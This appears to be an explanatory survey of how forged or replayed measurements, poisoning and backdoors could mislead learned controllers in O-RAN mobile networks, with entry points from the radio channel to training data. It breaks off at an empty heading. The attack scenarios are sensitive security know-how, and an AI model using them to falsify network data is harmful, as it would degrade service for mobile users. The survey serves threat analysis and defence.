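# Forged and replayed sensing data against learned controllers in open radio access networks (O-RAN)

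## How does a RAN Intelligent Controller turn measurements into decisions?

A radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations that connect phones and other devices to a mobile network by radio, and the software that runs them. For a long time, a base station came from a single vendor as a sealed unit, and the operator could change little about how it worked. O-RAN splits the base station into parts connected by published interfaces and lets outside software make some of the decisions about who gets which radio resources. Much of that software contains machine-learning models, and it relies on measurements from other equipment, so a false measurement can produce a wrong decision even when the software works correctly.

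The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, writes the specifications. *Understanding O-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2022) dates the Alliance to 2018, when two operator-led initiatives merged. The specifications still change. The Alliance's *O-RAN Architecture Description*, in the edition published by the European standards body ETSI (2026), has reached version 14.

### The parts of the network

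An O-RAN base station has three parts. The radio unit (RU) sits at the cell site near the antennas and does the simplest signal processing, mainly Fourier transforms that convert samples between time and frequency. The distributed unit (DU) does the rest of the low-level signal processing and the scheduling, deciding which device may use which slice of time and frequency. The central unit (CU) manages each device's connection, including handovers between cells, and encrypts and reorders its packets. The DU and CU can run on ordinary servers some distance from the antennas, and the three parts may come from different vendors.

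Two RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs) sit above the base stations. The near-real-time RIC runs control loops that take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. It usually serves several base stations, so one decision rule can affect hundreds or thousands of devices. Its control applications, called xApps, which may come from third parties, are separate programs that share a database of network information. The non-real-time RIC runs loops longer than a second. It hosts rApps, which use data from wider areas and longer periods, set goals for the near-real-time RIC and manage model training.

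Some decisions cannot wait 10 milliseconds, for instance the choice of beam for a moving phone. Researchers have proposed dApps for these, small applications inside the base station itself. The standard does not yet include them. *SoK* (2026), a review of decision software in network control loops, places dApps outside the standardised two-tier hierarchy, and a separate real-time RIC is likewise only a research proposal, according to *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025). Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, a survey of O-RAN data, compare the applications by speed and by what they read:

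| Application | Where it runs | Loop time | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | Non-real-time RIC | Above 1 s | Network-wide data, past observations, management records |
| xApp | Near-real-time RIC | 10 ms to 1 s | Recent measurements from base stations, policies from rApps |
| dApp | DU or CU | Under 10 ms | Radio data and local data from the host machine |

The A1 interface carries policies from the non-real-time RIC to the near-real-time RIC, such as a service-quality target for a group of devices or a preference for certain cells. Each policy sets a goal, and the xApps choose the commands to meet it. The feedback over A1 shows only whether a policy is in force, so the non-real-time RIC needs other reports to determine the policy's effect on users.

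The E2 interface carries measurements from the DUs and CUs, which the specifications call E2 nodes, to the near-real-time RIC, and carries commands back. Each message has an outer layer that handles connections and subscriptions, and an inner layer, the service model, that defines what the content means. The service model for key performance measurements (KPMs) carries regular reports on quantities such as load, throughput and errors. The one for RAN control carries commands, such as handing a device over to another cell, and reports of the signal strengths that devices measure. An E2 node can also pause a procedure, send the RIC a request and start a timer. If the timer runs out before the RIC answers, the node either continues the procedure on its own or drops it, depending on its configuration.

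### One decision, from report to command

Traffic steering means choosing which cell serves each device. A traditional base station hands a device over when a neighbouring cell's signal exceeds the current cell's by a set margin. This rule uses little information about the wider network, so it can send a phone to a cell that has a strong signal but is already full.

Lacava, Polese and colleagues (2022), in *Programmable and Customized Intelligence for Traffic Steering in 5G Networks*, built a traffic-steering xApp and ran it on a working near-real-time RIC connected to a simulated network of up to 126 devices and 8 base stations. The xApp first sends the E2 nodes a subscription request listing the KPMs and signal measurements it needs and how often it needs them. The nodes accept and start streaming the data. One service on the RIC stores the raw reports, and another aligns each device's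 reports in time. The xApp then fetches the combined record for each device and runs its model on it. If the model's output is a handover, the xApp sends a control message naming the device and the target cell, and the base station carries out the handover. In simulation, the xApp raised throughput and spectral efficiency (data carried per unit of bandwidth) by an average of 50% over traditional handover rules.

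When a report goes missing, the service that prepares the data looks back over a short window, from tens to a few hundred milliseconds, and uses an older value. So even without an attack, the model sometimes bases decisions on outdated data.

Collecting the data, sending them, running the model and executing the command must all fit within the loop's one-second limit. Reporting alone can take a good part of that time. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Groen, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) describes a testbed with ten devices in which reports arrived every 250 milliseconds, at an average of 3.5 megabits per second. An E2 node acknowledges a control message, but only later KPM reports show whether the device is better off. *SoK* therefore treats acknowledgement and improvement as separate milestones and calls for a check on the outcome. That check ordinarily depends on the same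 reporting path as the original decision.

The O-RAN Software Community, which publishes open-source reference code for the RIC, divides steering among several xApps. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence, which starts with a monitoring xApp writing incoming KPMs to the database. Every 10 milliseconds, an anomaly-detection xApp looks for devices with unusually poor service, using a model that flags records unlike the rest, and sends a list of them to the steering xApp. The steering xApp then requests forecasts from a quality-prediction xApp for each listed device's neighbouring cells and compares them under the current A1 policy. The O-RAN Software Community's *User's Guide* adds a further xApp that turns the decision into an E2 command. Only the monitoring xApp handles the reports as they arrive. The detector and the predictor read the database and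 treat its contents as the state of the network.

Traffic steering has also run on commercial products. *Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing* (2024) describes an interoperability event in autumn 2023 at which a steering xApp from Rimedo Labs ran on Juniper's near-real-time RIC, connected to test software from Keysight. The xApp took cell load from KPM reports and signal strength from RAN-control reports, and triggered handovers with RAN-control commands.

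### The controller as a function

Lacava and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in which situation. The result of the learning is a policy (a different thing from the A1 policies above), which is simply a function from situations to actions. For one device, the input includes the signal quality of the current and neighbouring cells, the share of each cell's capacity in use, the number of active devices in each, and a cost for moving again soon after the last handover. The possible outputs form a short list: hand over to cell 1, to cell 2, and so on up to cell $N$, or stay. Written out, with $o_t$ for the observations at time $t$ and $A$ for the list of actions,

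$$a_t = \pi(o_t) = \arg\max_{a \in A} Q(o_t, a).$$

$Q(o,a)$ is the learned estimate of the immediate and future reward if the controller takes action $a$ when it observes $o$. The reward for a device is the gain in the logarithm of its throughput, multiplied by a weight for that device, minus a penalty for the handover. The logarithm makes an increase from 1 to 2 megabits per second count as much as an increase from 10 to 20.

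The function $\pi$ acts on reported measurements, not on the network's true state. Let $s_t$ be the true state and $m$ the process of measuring and reporting it, so that $o_t = m(s_t)$ when the reports are accurate. If something replaces $o_t$ with a false $\tilde{o}_t$, the controller computes $\pi(\tilde{o}_t)$, which is the right action for a network in which $\tilde{o}_t$ is true. Suppose a phone gets 20 megabits per second in cell A and would get 8 in cell B. Given accurate reports, the model keeps the phone in cell A. If cell B's reports understate its load, so that the forecast for B is 30, the same model orders a handover and the phone's rate drops to 8. This can happen even if the model has no bugs and was trained perfectly.

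Aizikovich and colleagues built a case of this kind, in which one cell alters its own reports and the open-source steering flow sends it devices it would not otherwise serve. Their attacker's motive is money, since an operator that shares a network with others may be paid by the number of devices its cells serve.

Better training on honest data does not fix the problem, because the error lies in the input. Fixing it takes information that the false report does not affect, such as the phone's own measurements, the reports of other cells or the recent past. False inputs mislead a fixed rule that compares two signal strengths just as well as they mislead a learned model. Learning adds to the problem partly through the number of inputs. Lacava and colleagues' setup can stream 40 different KPMs, and no engineer can tell from the model's weights which small combination of changes would tip a decision.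 Learning also gives an attacker a second way in, because the model's behaviour comes from recorded data. In the steering xApp, the throughput figure that defines the reward is itself a KPM, so false reports in the training records would distort both the reward and the inputs.

### Names for the kinds of false data

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks on models by the stage at which they happen. In *evasion*, the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model while it is in use, so that its output changes. The change is often so small that the altered input still resembles the original. In O-RAN, evasion also includes entirely synthetic inputs (Groen and colleagues).

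*Poisoning* happens during training. The attacker inserts or alters training samples, or in some cases changes the model's parameters directly. Groen and colleagues give the example of a device that reports low throughput when its throughput is high. An xApp trained on such records will make worse decisions later, even if every live report is honest.

A *backdoor* is a more selective form of poisoning. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, and then does what the attacker wants. Groen and colleagues describe an xApp that divides network capacity among groups of users and treats some of them unfairly whenever the trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the live data, which makes them harder to carry out than plain poisoning.

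Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and how it was trained, and researchers use this case to find the worst that could happen. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but can sometimes send it inputs and see the outputs.

Unlike these terms, *forged* and *replayed* describe where the false data came from. Forged data are made up or altered. Replayed data are genuine data that someone has captured and sent again, later or from another place. For example, a KPM report from three in the morning, sent again at noon, describes an almost empty cell, though its numbers were correct when first sent. The report would pass a check that it came from the right base station, so protection against replay is a separate property from authentication (Groen and colleagues list it separately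 for the encryption they tested on E2). An attacker can use either kind of data for evasion, if the data reach a model in use, or for poisoning, if they end up in a training set.

### Measuring the surroundings with the same signal

KPMs describe the network's own traffic. A base station can also measure what is around it, as radar does, by picking up echoes of the signal it already sends to phones. This is usually called integrated sensing and communication (ISAC). Baena, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Native ISAC Support in O-RAN Architectures for 6G* that the existing E2 service models carry no distance, speed or angle data, so for now only prototypes send sensing data to the RIC.

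Radio waves travel at the speed of light, $c$, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the transmitter and receiver stand together, an echo from an object at distance $R$ returns after

$$\tau = \frac{2R}{c},$$

so an object 60 metres away returns its echo after 400 nanoseconds. If the object approaches at speed $v$, the echo comes back at a slightly higher frequency than the signal that went out. The difference is the Doppler shift, $f_D = 2vf_c/c$, where $f_c$ is the frequency of the carrier. For a person walking at 1.5 metres per second towards a 3.35-gigahertz base station it is about 33 hertz, or one part in a hundred million.

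The receiver can separate two echoes only if their delays differ by about $1/B$ or more, where $B$ is the bandwidth of the signal. Since the path covers the distance twice, the smallest separable difference in distance is

$$\Delta R = \frac{c}{2B}.$$

With a bandwidth of 122.88 megahertz, the range resolution is about 1.2 metres. Two people closer together than that, at the same angle and moving at the same speed, appear as one person.

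A 5G signal is full of user data, which seems a poor basis for radar, but the base station knows exactly what it sent. 5G spreads the data over many narrow frequencies, called subcarriers, a method known as orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM). The receiver divides what came back on each subcarrier by what went out on it. The data cancel, and the effect of the surroundings remains. In slightly simplified form, for subcarrier $n$ and time slot $m$,

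$$\frac{Y[m,n]}{X[m,n]} \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \, e^{-j2\pi n \Delta f \tau_i} \, e^{\,j2\pi f_{D,i} m T_s},$$

where $X$ is the signal sent, $Y$ the signal received, $\alpha_i$ the strength of the echo from object $i$, $\Delta f$ the spacing between subcarriers and $T_s$ the time between slots. Delay turns the phase of the echo a little further on each successive subcarrier, and motion turns it a little further in each successive slot. One Fourier transform across the subcarriers gives distance, and another across the slots gives speed. The output is a *range-Doppler map*, a grid with distance along one side and speed along the other, in which a bright cell suggests an object at that distance moving at that speed.

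*Real-Time Symbol-Domain OFDM Radar in an OpenAirInterface 5G Base Station* (Saifullin, Ahmed and Alouini, 2026) describes a radar built into an open-source 5G base station. The radar used 58.29 megahertz of bandwidth, which gives distance cells of 2.57 metres, and combined 64 slots over 160 milliseconds, which gives speed cells of 0.28 metres per second. Before searching this map of distance and speed, the software subtracts the average over time at each distance to remove walls and furniture. A detector then compares each cell with its neighbours and lists up to 64 detections, each with a distance, speed, power and signal-to-noise ratio. In a room where a person walked between roughly 3 and 12 metres away, the radar detected the walker in 97.6% of the usable 160-millisecond windows. It could only measure speeds up to 8.95 metres per second in either direction, so a faster object, such as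 a car in a town, would appear on the map at the wrong speed.

The base station senses with whatever part of the band it is using, so its map is coarser when traffic is light. When Saifullin and colleagues reprocessed the same walk with about a seventh of the bandwidth, the distance cells grew to 17.41 metres, and at a fixed level of added noise the detection rate fell from 95.8% to 43.9%.

In *monostatic* sensing, the transmitter and receiver are in the same place, so the receiver must pick out faint echoes while its own transmitter is sending nearby. The echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to a sixteenth. Combining many samples makes up for much of this. *OFDM Waveform for Monostatic ISAC in 6G* (2026) explains that averaging $N$ measurements improves the signal-to-noise ratio by $10\log_{10}N$ decibels. Saifullin and colleagues measured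 a total gain of 57.62 decibels, a factor of more than half a million.

In *bistatic* sensing, the transmitter and receiver are in different places. This avoids most of the self-interference, but the two need a common clock because a timing error between them becomes a distance error. The delay gives the length of the whole path from transmitter to object to receiver. One measurement places the object somewhere on an ellipse with the two stations at its foci, and finding where on the ellipse requires an angle or another receiver. *Bi-Static Sensing in OFDM Wireless Systems for Indoor Scenarios* (2024) accordingly gives the resolution without the factor of two, as $c/B$, or 0.6 metres for a bandwidth of 500 megahertz.

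Saifullin and colleagues also found a false reading that occurred without any attack. Some of the transmitted signal leaked straight into the receiving antenna, about a metre away. Neither antenna moved, so the leak should have shown a speed of zero. At one carrier frequency, however, a small mismatch between the radio's transmit and receive tuning rotated the leak's phase 28.57 times a second, giving it an apparent speed of 1.286 metres per second, roughly walking pace. Choosing a slightly different carrier frequency removed the false speed. The prototype infers moving objects from the delays and phase changes recorded in the map, then sends them to the near-real-time RIC as a list of detections. These detections are part of $o_t$ for any xApp that reads the list.

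## What sensing data do these controllers receive today, and what is planned?

Controllers read, or researchers want them to read, three kinds of data: KPMs, spectrograms and echo-based sensing results. Spectrograms show which transmitters are active at which frequencies, and a model can use them to recognise interference. Only KPMs are supported by both a finished standard and commercial products.

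The E2 service models fix the format of KPM reports closely enough for products from different companies to work together, as the 2023 interoperability event showed. 5G also has a standard way to measure distance, though only to phones. *Enabling Programmable Inference and ISAC at the 6GR Edge with dApps* (Polese, Gangula and Melodia, 2026) explains that the phone sends a known signal, and the base station works out how it arrived, including its reflections. The base station then reduces this to a single timing figure, discards the rest, and sends the figure to a location server in the core network without going through the RIC.

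A spectrogram plots received power over time and frequency, so a jammer or a neighbouring system appears as a bright shape. Making one requires I/Q samples, the pairs of numbers in which a radio records the strength and phase of what it receives, and E2 does not carry them. Polese and colleagues calculate that the samples of a 100-megahertz signal take about 3 gigabits per second, compared with 3.5 megabits per second for the E2 reports in Groen and colleagues' ten-device testbed. Developers of an xApp that classifies interference from spectrograms must therefore add their own route for the data, and the published examples run on research testbeds.

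E2 has no format for echo results either, and three designs from 2025 and 2026 would give the RIC access to them.

### The E2SM-SENS proposal

The design that Baena and colleagues published in March 2026 starts in the distributed unit (DU), where a dApp reads the I/Q samples arriving from the radio unit and calculates delay, Doppler shift and angle of arrival. They do this in the DU because following a moving target can require a response in under a millisecond, too fast for the near-real-time RIC. This argument is stronger for some uses than for others, because their own table of requirements allows 20 milliseconds for tracking a drone and 5 for managing beams, and only industrial control needs a response in under one.

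The dApp reports to the RIC through a new service model called E2SM-SENS. Each report contains the delay, Doppler shift and angle, along with the base station's self-interference level, a timestamp and a confidence level. An xApp subscribes to these reports much as it does to KPMs. It can receive one every 5 milliseconds, or only when something changes, such as a jump in echo energy. It can also send the base station commands to adjust a beam, sense more often or retune the canceller that removes self-interference. A new type of A1 policy would let rApps set sensing priorities for whole areas.

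The proposal also changes the fronthaul, the link between the radio unit and the DU. The DU can compare an echo with the signal sent only if it knows which transmission produced each block of received samples, and current fronthaul messages do not include this information. Baena and colleagues would add four fields: a 64-bit transmission time, a 16-bit number for the waveform, an 8-bit number for the beam and a single bit that marks slots used for sensing. They ask for a timestamp finer than a microsecond, but it would have to be much finer, because an error of one microsecond in the round-trip time changes an object's estimated distance by 150 metres.

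A radio unit with 64 antennas and 100 megahertz of bandwidth produces around 200 gigabits of raw samples per second, but a typical fronthaul link carries 25. Such a unit would have to summarise the echoes itself, in a format that no O-RAN specification yet defines.

The prototype tested only the reporting path. Baena and colleagues connected a dApp to an xApp using FlexRIC, an open-source RIC, and passed messages between them with a general-purpose messaging library. The dApp ran a Fourier transform on samples from software-defined radios and reported the resulting spectral features. It did not detect targets or estimate distances, so its reports were closer to a spectrogram than to radar data.

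Over 10 trials and about 35,000 samples, half the reports reached the xApp within 3.9 milliseconds and 95% within 10.2. Commands took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to travel back. The two medians add up to 4.6 milliseconds, which Baena and colleagues call the closed-loop latency. This figure excludes the time to collect and process an echo, run a model and change anything at the radio. Collection alone could take far longer than transport, since Saifullin and colleagues' radar needed 160 milliseconds of signal for each map. The tests did include one real control action, in which the xApp shortened the reporting interval from 100 to 20 and then 10 milliseconds, and the dApp applied each change.

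### Two other designs

Polese and colleagues published a broader design in the same month. Several dApps run side by side in the DU, for example one each for monostatic sensing, bistatic sensing and measuring distances to phones. They read I/Q samples and channel estimates through a new interface called E3. xApps in the near-real-time RIC then combine results from many base stations into tracks or maps. An "ISAC Orchestrator" in the operator's management system trains the sensing models, chooses one for each site and replaces it if its accuracy or false-alarm rate gets worse. Polese and colleagues describe their work as complementary to that of Baena and colleagues, and their design would also need a sensing service model on E2.

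They support it with a calculation and an experiment. The calculation gives the smallest error that any method could achieve for a small drone 500 metres away, depending on how much raw data the dApp receives. The limit on distance error is about 3.6 metres at 300 megabits per second and below 0.2 metres at 3 gigabits per second. Because every site would need data rates like these, they conclude that the first stage of processing has to stay at the base station. The experiment used an open-source 5G testbed indoors. A dApp that kept 20 successive channel estimates in full found the distance to a phone to within a metre more than 90% of the time, while the standard method, which uses a single timing figure, failed completely. The phone was transmitting, so the experiment involved no echo from a passive object.

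*Analysis of an Architecture for Integrated Sensing and Communication in 5G OpenRAN* (Lindenschmitt, Kakani and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the RIC does more of the processing. The design adds a second, receive-only radio unit, called a sniffer, to the cell site because no radio unit on the market could send and receive at once on the same frequency. The sniffer gets a copy of the samples that the first unit transmits, so it can match echoes to signals without new fronthaul fields. It computes the range-Doppler map itself and sends it on encrypted. Software in the near-real-time RIC then detects and classifies objects, checks for anomalies, removes personal information and passes the result to a sensing application, also in the RIC. That application could guide a factory vehicle or predict which beam a phone will need next.

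Lindenschmitt and colleagues argue that their design needs no changes to the communication radio's specifications, but that does not explain how a range-Doppler map would reach the RIC. They did not build a prototype.

| Design | Where echoes become measurements | What the near-real-time RIC receives | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindenschmitt and colleagues (2025) | Second radio unit that only listens | Range-Doppler maps | Analysis only |
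| Baena and colleagues (2026) | dApp in the DU | Delay, Doppler shift and angle | Latency of the reporting path |
| Polese and colleagues (2026) | Several dApps in the DU | Detections and estimates from many sites | Calculated error limits, and distance to a phone |

The choice also affects how much the RIC could check for itself. A range-Doppler map shows the noise and clutter around a bright cell, which a list of distances and speeds leaves out, so an xApp that receives only the list has to rely on whatever produced it.

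### The state of standards

None of these designs is a standard. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, is still setting requirements and running studies. According to Baena and colleagues, Release 19 of its standards described 32 use cases for sensing and set accuracy requirements, such as 1 to 10 metres for position. It also produced a common model of how signals reflect off drones, people and vehicles, so that companies can compare proposals in simulation.

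Release 20 started in June 2025. According to *Channel Modeling, Evaluation Scenarios, and Proof-of-Concept Results from an Industry Perspective* (Mollén, Ericsson, 2026), its radio work consists of evaluations for 5G-Advanced, the later versions of 5G, from August 2025 to February 2026, then a 6G study from April 2026 to January 2027. The study covers six arrangements of transmitter and receiver, some involving phones, and 3GPP may not write specifications for all of them. Baena and colleagues expect the binding 6G specifications in Release 21, with the final freeze in March 2029.

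Mollén also presents simulated results for the Release 20 drone scenario, in which base stations 500 metres apart search for drones flying at heights of 25 to 300 metres. The network detected 96.08% of the drones, against a target of 95%, and had a false-alarm rate of 1.53%, against a limit of 5%. Mollén treats these figures as a best case. The simulation leaves out interference from other sites, and nothing moves except the drones. A position counts as a detection only if at least three transmission points report it, which reduces false alarms but also loses some real detections. The simulated network senses with known reference signals. Lindenschmitt and colleagues advise against such predictable signals in public networks, since they make a false echo easier to prepare, and recommend using users' data instead.

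The O-RAN Alliance has studied integrated sensing and communication (ISAC) mainly in its next Generation Research Group, whose reports are not specifications. The group published a report on uses for dApps in October 2024 and another on dApp architecture in February 2026. According to Polese and colleagues, both reports mention ISAC but do not explain how it would run. An ETSI group published reports on ISAC use cases and channel models in 2025. In March 2026, Baena and colleagues found that there was still no standard interface for sensing reports or the fronthaul data used to produce them.

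### Field trials

Trials have moved faster than the standards, and nearly all of them concern drones. Blackman (2026), in *From missiles to pizzas*, attributes this pace to cheap drones in warfare, which pushed sensing, a function meant for 6G, into late 5G networks. Ericsson (2026) announced a proof of concept at its Texas headquarters in February. In July it ran a demonstration with the operator AT&T outside AT&T Stadium in Arlington during the football World Cup. According to AT&T's *The Future Takes Flight* (2026), Ericsson put its radios on existing towers at several sites and combined their observations. The system detected several drones flying at 300 to 400 feet (about 90 to 120 metres) and tracked their position, speed and height.

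De Looper (2026), in *Network sensing*, reports a demonstration at three commercial 5G sites, with tracking at up to 6 kilometres and no new hardware. The claim of no new hardware seems to conflict with AT&T's statement that Ericsson deployed radios for the purpose. AT&T gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, so the demonstration shows that the technique works outdoors but not how often it fails.

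Ericsson and Erillisverkot, Finland's operator for critical communications, completed a proof of concept with three mobile sites at Vuosaari Harbour in Helsinki. A trial in Poland combined Ericsson's radio sensing with acoustic drone detectors from the software company Asseco, according to Evertiq's *Ericsson turns mobile networks into drone detection systems* (2026).

On 2 November 2026 Ericsson announced the Ericsson ISAC System, promising small commercial pilots in 2027 and wider deployment from 2028 (Baldock, 2026, *Ericsson's adds drone-sensing ISAC capabilities to mobile networks*). The pilots will cover only sensing, and Ericsson plans to add communication as the system develops towards 6G.

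Lockheed Martin has demonstrated a prototype of a rival system, NetSense, according to its *Startup Speed, Mission Focus* (2026). NetSense works in the 5G spectrum of the US operator Verizon and, according to Lockheed Martin's *NetSense™ system combines 5G, commercial technology and AI*, uses radio measurements that the network already collects. Deutsche Telekom's drone detection service instead relies on dedicated sensors, and the company's *Digital X* (2026) describes detection by the mobile network itself as a future capability.

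In all these systems, the echo data go to people and to security systems outside the RAN. Ericsson's product sends tracks and classifications to authorised command systems, and NetSense sends alerts to customers. In a demonstration that DroneLife describes, AI software flagged an approaching drone as a possible threat, and an Ericsson employee flew another drone out to meet it. Neither AT&T's account nor Ericsson's description of its product includes a RIC.

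In O-RAN, parts of a control loop exist in separate prototypes. Saifullin and colleagues' prototype delivers real detections to a near-real-time RIC, while Baena and colleagues' returns commands from an xApp that has received no detections. As far as published accounts show, no RIC in a commercial network yet moves a beam, hands over a phone or reassigns spectrum in response to an echo. A false echo in one of the drone trials would therefore mislead the people watching for drones before it misled any of the network's controllers.

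## Where between the air and the controller can false data enter?

A signal-strength measurement passes through several machines before a model uses it. Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, traced the route for an xApp that decides which cell serves each phone. Base stations transmit known reference signals. Each phone measures how strongly it receives them from the cells around it and reports the figures to the cell that serves it. That cell collects the reports and sends them to the near-real-time RIC, where the xApp converts them into inputs for its model. They identify the air around the phones, the links that carry the reports, and the xApp itself as places where an attacker could change the figures. The shared database in the open-source RIC is a fourth such place, and the training set is a fifth if the operator keeps the records to train models.

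*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022), an early academic analysis, starts from the attackers instead and lists six kinds: developers of O-RAN applications, developers of the RIC's own software, suppliers of the container software in which applications run, suppliers of hardware, users of phones and other devices, and outside suppliers of data or models. For each, it records which data the attacker could read or change and how much of the model the attacker could see. The industry's own list is the O-RAN Alliance's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025). *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) covers malicious applications on the non-real-time RIC, and the attack by Aizikovich and colleagues comes from a dishonest cell.

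| Where | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can change | What stays out of reach | Who assumes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio channel | A transmitter near the phones | Signal strengths that those phones measure | Reported load, reports already sent | Balakrishnan and colleagues |
| User device | Control of one or more devices | The reports that those devices send | Other devices' reports, the model's internals | Habler and colleagues |
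| Base-station part | Ownership of an E2 node, or a break-in | Everything that node reports | Reports from other nodes | Aizikovich and colleagues, O-RAN Alliance |
| E2 link | A place on the link, and weak or missing protection | Messages in transit | The contents of properly protected messages | Balakrishnan and colleagues, O-RAN Alliance |
| Shared database | A malicious or hijacked xApp that may write to it | Records that other xApps read | Records that access rules protect | Habler and colleagues, O-RAN Alliance |
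| Training data | Write access to a data source or a stored training set | What the model learns | Live inputs, without a second position | Habler and colleagues, O-RAN Alliance, Riggio |

Entry points get harder to access from the radio channel to the database, but they also let an attacker falsify more data. Anyone can own a phone, which gives them control of only that phone's reports. An xApp with write access to the database could alter the records of every cell the RIC serves, but few people can install one.

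### How the industry rates these threats

The O-RAN Alliance scores each threat from 1 to 3 for severity and for likelihood, then multiplies the two. A product of 6 or 9 counts as high risk. The likelihood score is based on factors such as how many interfaces the system exposes, what privileges the attacker needs and whether the O-RAN specifications already contain a suitable control, not on a count of past attacks. The Alliance also reasons that attackers are less likely to do damage that operators would notice quickly, so it tends to score spying as more likely than disruption. False measurements fit this scheme poorly because they can do damage without causing an obvious failure.

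The threat model leaves out phones and antennas, where the path of a measurement begins, because they lie outside the system that the Alliance defines. It also assumes that administrators, integrators and operators are trustworthy. Yet the same document adopts "zero trust", a set of security principles under which an adversary may already be inside the network and owning the equipment is not enough to be trusted.

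The document also lists the protections each kind of data needs. Measurements sent over E2 need confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and replay protection. For the database in the near-real-time RIC, the list includes confidentiality, integrity, availability and authenticity, but not replay protection. For training data, it includes replay protection in transit but not in storage. The threat model thus treats replay as a transmission problem, although an old record in a database can mislead a model just as an old message can.

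### The air and the phone

Balakrishnan and colleagues' model does not read signal power directly. For cell $i$ and phone $j$, the xApp estimates how much data the link could carry, then divides by the number of phones that the cell serves:

$$c_{ij} = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{P_{ij}}{N_0}\right), \qquad r_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{n_i}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the reported power, $N_0$ the noise power and $n_i$ the number of connected phones. If the reported power is 15 times the noise, the link could carry 4 bits per second per hertz, and each phone in a cell of 10 gets 0.4. An attacker who distorts the measurement so that the phone reports 31 times the noise raises the link rate to 5 and the share per phone to 0.5. The attacker cannot change the number of phones, so the share rises in proportion to the link rate.

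An attacker inside the xApp has more freedom than one who transmits interference. Let $f$ be the whole calculation that turns signal powers $P$ into model inputs, and let $\Delta$ be the attacker's change. Interference gives the model $f(P + \Delta)$, while a compromised xApp gives it $f(P) + \Delta$, which can be a combination of inputs that no real signal strengths would produce. Balakrishnan and colleagues accordingly rank the attacker who writes the model's inputs directly as the strongest, followed by one who distorts the measurements of all phones and then one who distorts those of only some.

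Even the weakest of these attackers knows a good deal about the model. In the main case, the attacker knows the model and its parameters and uses them to find a small change that alters the decision. Alternatively, the attacker can practise on a substitute model with the same architecture. Habler and colleagues assume that a phone user has only a general idea of what the model does and knows only the decisions that affect the phone. Someone with a transmitter in the street is usually closer to the phone user's position than to an insider's, so results for interference guided by full knowledge of the model describe something near the worst case.

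A false report from one phone can affect other users. When a phone asks for a handover, the xApp that Balakrishnan and colleagues studied also reconsiders other phones at the edges of nearby cells, using inputs summed over many phones and cells. A traditional handover rule compares one phone's signal strengths, so it would confine most of the error to that phone.

The O-RAN Alliance covers the radio channel itself, with entries for jamming and forged signals. One entry concerns forged broadcast signals, which a phone would have to recognise as coming from a radio unit that its operator does not run. 3GPP had studied digital signatures for this purpose but had not agreed on them. Another entry concerns devices that may use a band only while its licensed user is silent. An attacker can imitate that user's signal and make the devices leave a free band. This is already false sensing, since the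 devices decide by listening to their surroundings. Neither entry concerns radar-like echoes, which reach the base station's antenna without a phone reporting them.

### Base stations in shared networks

A cell's KPMs and its phones' signal reports all reach the RIC through the E2 node, so whoever controls the node can change nearly everything the RIC receives about that cell. The O-RAN Alliance lists a malicious E2 node as a threat and attributes it to weak mutual authentication, meaning that the node and the RIC do not properly check each other's identity. Strong authentication keeps out unauthorized nodes, but it does not stop a node with a genuine identity from sending false data if its owner has altered the software.

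A single operator that runs both the cells and the RIC has little reason to falsify reports, because it loses money if phones end up in the wrong cell. False reports would then come from a fault, a break-in or a dishonest employee. This is a reasonable basis for treating each cell's reports as true, as the open-source steering software does.

Operators share sites and radio equipment to cut costs, so one controller may steer phones between cells that belong to competing companies. If payment depends on how many devices a cell serves, as in Aizikovich and colleagues' scenario, an operator can earn more by reporting false data that makes its cells look emptier or better than they are. The operator doesn't need to break in, because it already owns the equipment and holds its credentials.

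The O-RAN Alliance recognises part of this problem in the threat model's chapter on shared radio units, which a host operator owns and tenant operators also use. It names hosts and tenants among those who might alter or delete control messages, take over the clock that keeps the equipment synchronised, or read each other's data. That is hard to reconcile with the general assumption that operators are trustworthy. The Alliance notes elsewhere in the document that collaboration between the parties needs some mechanism for managing trust.

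A dishonest cell cannot alter what a competitor's cells report about themselves, and a phone that moves to a competitor's cell sends its later measurements through other equipment. The RIC can compare the dishonest cell's reports with both. While the phone stays in the dishonest cell, however, the evidence of poor service passes through that same cell. Of the six positions, this is the one where access is easiest to explain, since a motive and a contract are enough. But it requires a specific business arrangement, and the risk is much smaller where one company owns everything.

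### The links

An attacker on the E2 link, between the base station and the RIC, can read or rewrite their messages. The O-RAN Alliance says operators should protect E2 with IPsec, a standard method for encrypting and authenticating network traffic. If IPsec is set up correctly, an attacker without the keys can delay or block reports but cannot rewrite them unnoticed. The threat model rates a break-in through the open interfaces, including E2, as high in severity and medium in likelihood, which makes it a high risk. The rating reflects existing controls that are only moderately satisfactory and the attacker's need for direct access to the equipment.

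Balakrishnan and colleagues group together the links from cell to RIC, from RIC to xApp, and from one xApp to another. The differences between these links matter for defence because encryption on E2 ends at the RIC, so it protects only the first.

The data cross the fronthaul before they reach E2, and strict speed requirements there limit security processing. But the O-RAN Alliance rates tampering with user data on the fronthaul as a low risk, because the attacker would need physical access and considerable skill.

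### The shared database

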